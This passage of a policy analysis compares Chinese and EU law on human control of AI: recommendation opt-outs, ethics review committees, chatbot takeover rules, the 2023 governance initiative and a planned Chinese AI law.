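The 2022 rules give individuals the most definite power. The law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) lists short videos, search rankings and online shopping among the services the rules cover. Each service must let users turn off personalised recommendations and must explain the basic logic behind them. Article 22 also requires a channel for users' complaints, with a deadline for replying.

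If the shop owner uses the switch on a video app, the app can't choose videos based on what she watched last week, but an algorithm can still rank them, for example by popularity. The switch doesn't affect her loan.

The switch comes from Article 24, which already required companies to offer either an option that doesn't depend on personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse. The switch resembles the right to refuse AI services in the Ethical Norms, but the rules are narrower and enforceable.

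Article 11 of the same rules requires human intervention for a very different purpose. Services must set up manual intervention so that prominent places, such as home pages and trending-search lists, show content in line with "mainstream values". An employee who overrides the algorithm there may be carrying out government policy on speech, and the override gives users no control.

### Ethics committees

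The 2023 measures for science in general made institutions responsible for reviewing the ethics of their own research, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The AI measures of April 2026 build on that system. Under the 2025 draft, translated by CSET as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, companies, universities and others that create AI must set up an ethics committee or outsource the review.

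Ten government departments issued the final version. According to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), reviewers should look mainly at whether a system benefits people and treats them fairly, and at its "controllability and trustworthiness". The same phrase is the heading above the right to halt AI in the Ethical Norms. The committee's wording therefore now appears in a binding document, but this doesn't prove that the departments took it from the norms, and the phrase alone doesn't establish a right to halt AI.

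Some projects need a second review by outside experts. In an explanation of the measures, China Electronics News lists three kinds:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health

An organisation's own committee, or a service centre that it hires, reviews the project first and gives an opinion. The experts then check whether the opinion is compliant and reasonable, and have 30 days to reply. The committee makes the final decision based on their view. After approval, it keeps reviewing the project, generally at least every six months, and starts the process again if the risks change substantially.

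This resembles the EU group's human-in-command approach, because people decide whether and how a project goes ahead. But it does nothing for the person dealing with the finished system. The shop owner's lender probably wouldn't need the expert review, since a refused loan isn't obviously a risk to safety or health. The EU, by contrast, classes credit scoring as high-risk because of its effect on people's rights.

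The system is also very new. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported that the industry ministry began a pilot programme in selected provinces in May 2026 to work out how to apply the measures.

### Chatbots and safety frameworks

The notice for that pilot programme mentions emotional dependence as a growing risk, and China now has separate rules on chatbots that imitate people. The internet regulator's draft of December 2025 would have required companion services to offer an easy exit and not to obstruct users who want to leave. It would also have required a human employee to take over the conversation if a user clearly stated an intention to commit suicide.

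The draft is much more detailed than the Ethical Norms. Its exit clause closely resembles the Norms' right to leave an interaction. Its takeover clause requires a named company to have somebody ready to take over, which none of the Chinese principle sets does.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and TC260's draft guide are more ambitious, but both are only guidance. A lender that ignored them would not be breaking the law unless another rule required the same thing.

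### The initiative of 2023 and the planned AI law

In October 2023, China's foreign ministry repeated the strongest phrase in the Ethical Norms in a diplomatic proposal, the Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for ensuring that AI is always under human control (始终处于人类控制之下). The proposal is addressed to other countries and is not binding.

The norms do not say who is responsible for keeping AI under human control. The Chinese text of the initiative gives this responsibility to 研发主体, the organisations that research and develop AI. The same sentence calls on them to produce technology that people can audit, supervise, trace and trust, the same four qualities as in the 2019 principles. But the initiative omits the earlier rights to refuse a service, leave an interaction and halt a system, so human control becomes solely a task for developers.

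A national law could settle which version applies. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reported that in July 2026 a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, promised faster work on an AI law and called for AI development to be led by people (由人主導). The agency held another press conference on 3 November, and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the next day that China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation. China still had no unified national law on AI.

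A Chinese AI law may not be detailed. Yang and colleagues find that AI ethics is turning into law, institutions and engineering because principles alone lack force. But they also report that legal scholars are considering "declaratory" legislation, which sets a direction and leaves room for innovation. According to them, Zhang Ping of Peking University thinks this model would support industry and still clarify who is responsible for what. If China chose this model, a clause on human control could become law and remain as hard to enforce as it is in the Ethical Norms.

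### Opting out, human review and stopping

Chinese and EU law are closest on opting out of automated decisions, where they have much the same aim but differ in design. EU law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone, and Chinese law gives them a right to refuse one. The EU right has more exceptions but a clearer procedure, while the result of using the Chinese right is uncertain. China also requires services to let users turn off personalised recommendations.

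Chinese and EU law differ less on human review than the principle sets did, since the Chinese principles had no provision for challenging a decision. The shop owner can now demand an explanation and may get a person to look at her file. The driver is still better placed because he has an explicit right to human intervention when the bank relies on a contract or his consent. From December 2027, Article 14 should also give the bank employee who reviews his case the technical means to reverse the result, at least if the software is new enough.

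EU and Chinese law now differ on stopping an AI system. The EU guidelines and China's Ethical Norms both provided for it, and the Chinese wording was stronger. The EU then turned its provision into a legal duty on providers of high-risk systems, while China put takeover and shutdown mainly into guidance. The difference has no practical effect yet, because until the end of 2027 the AI Act will not require the driver's bank to have software that a person can stop.
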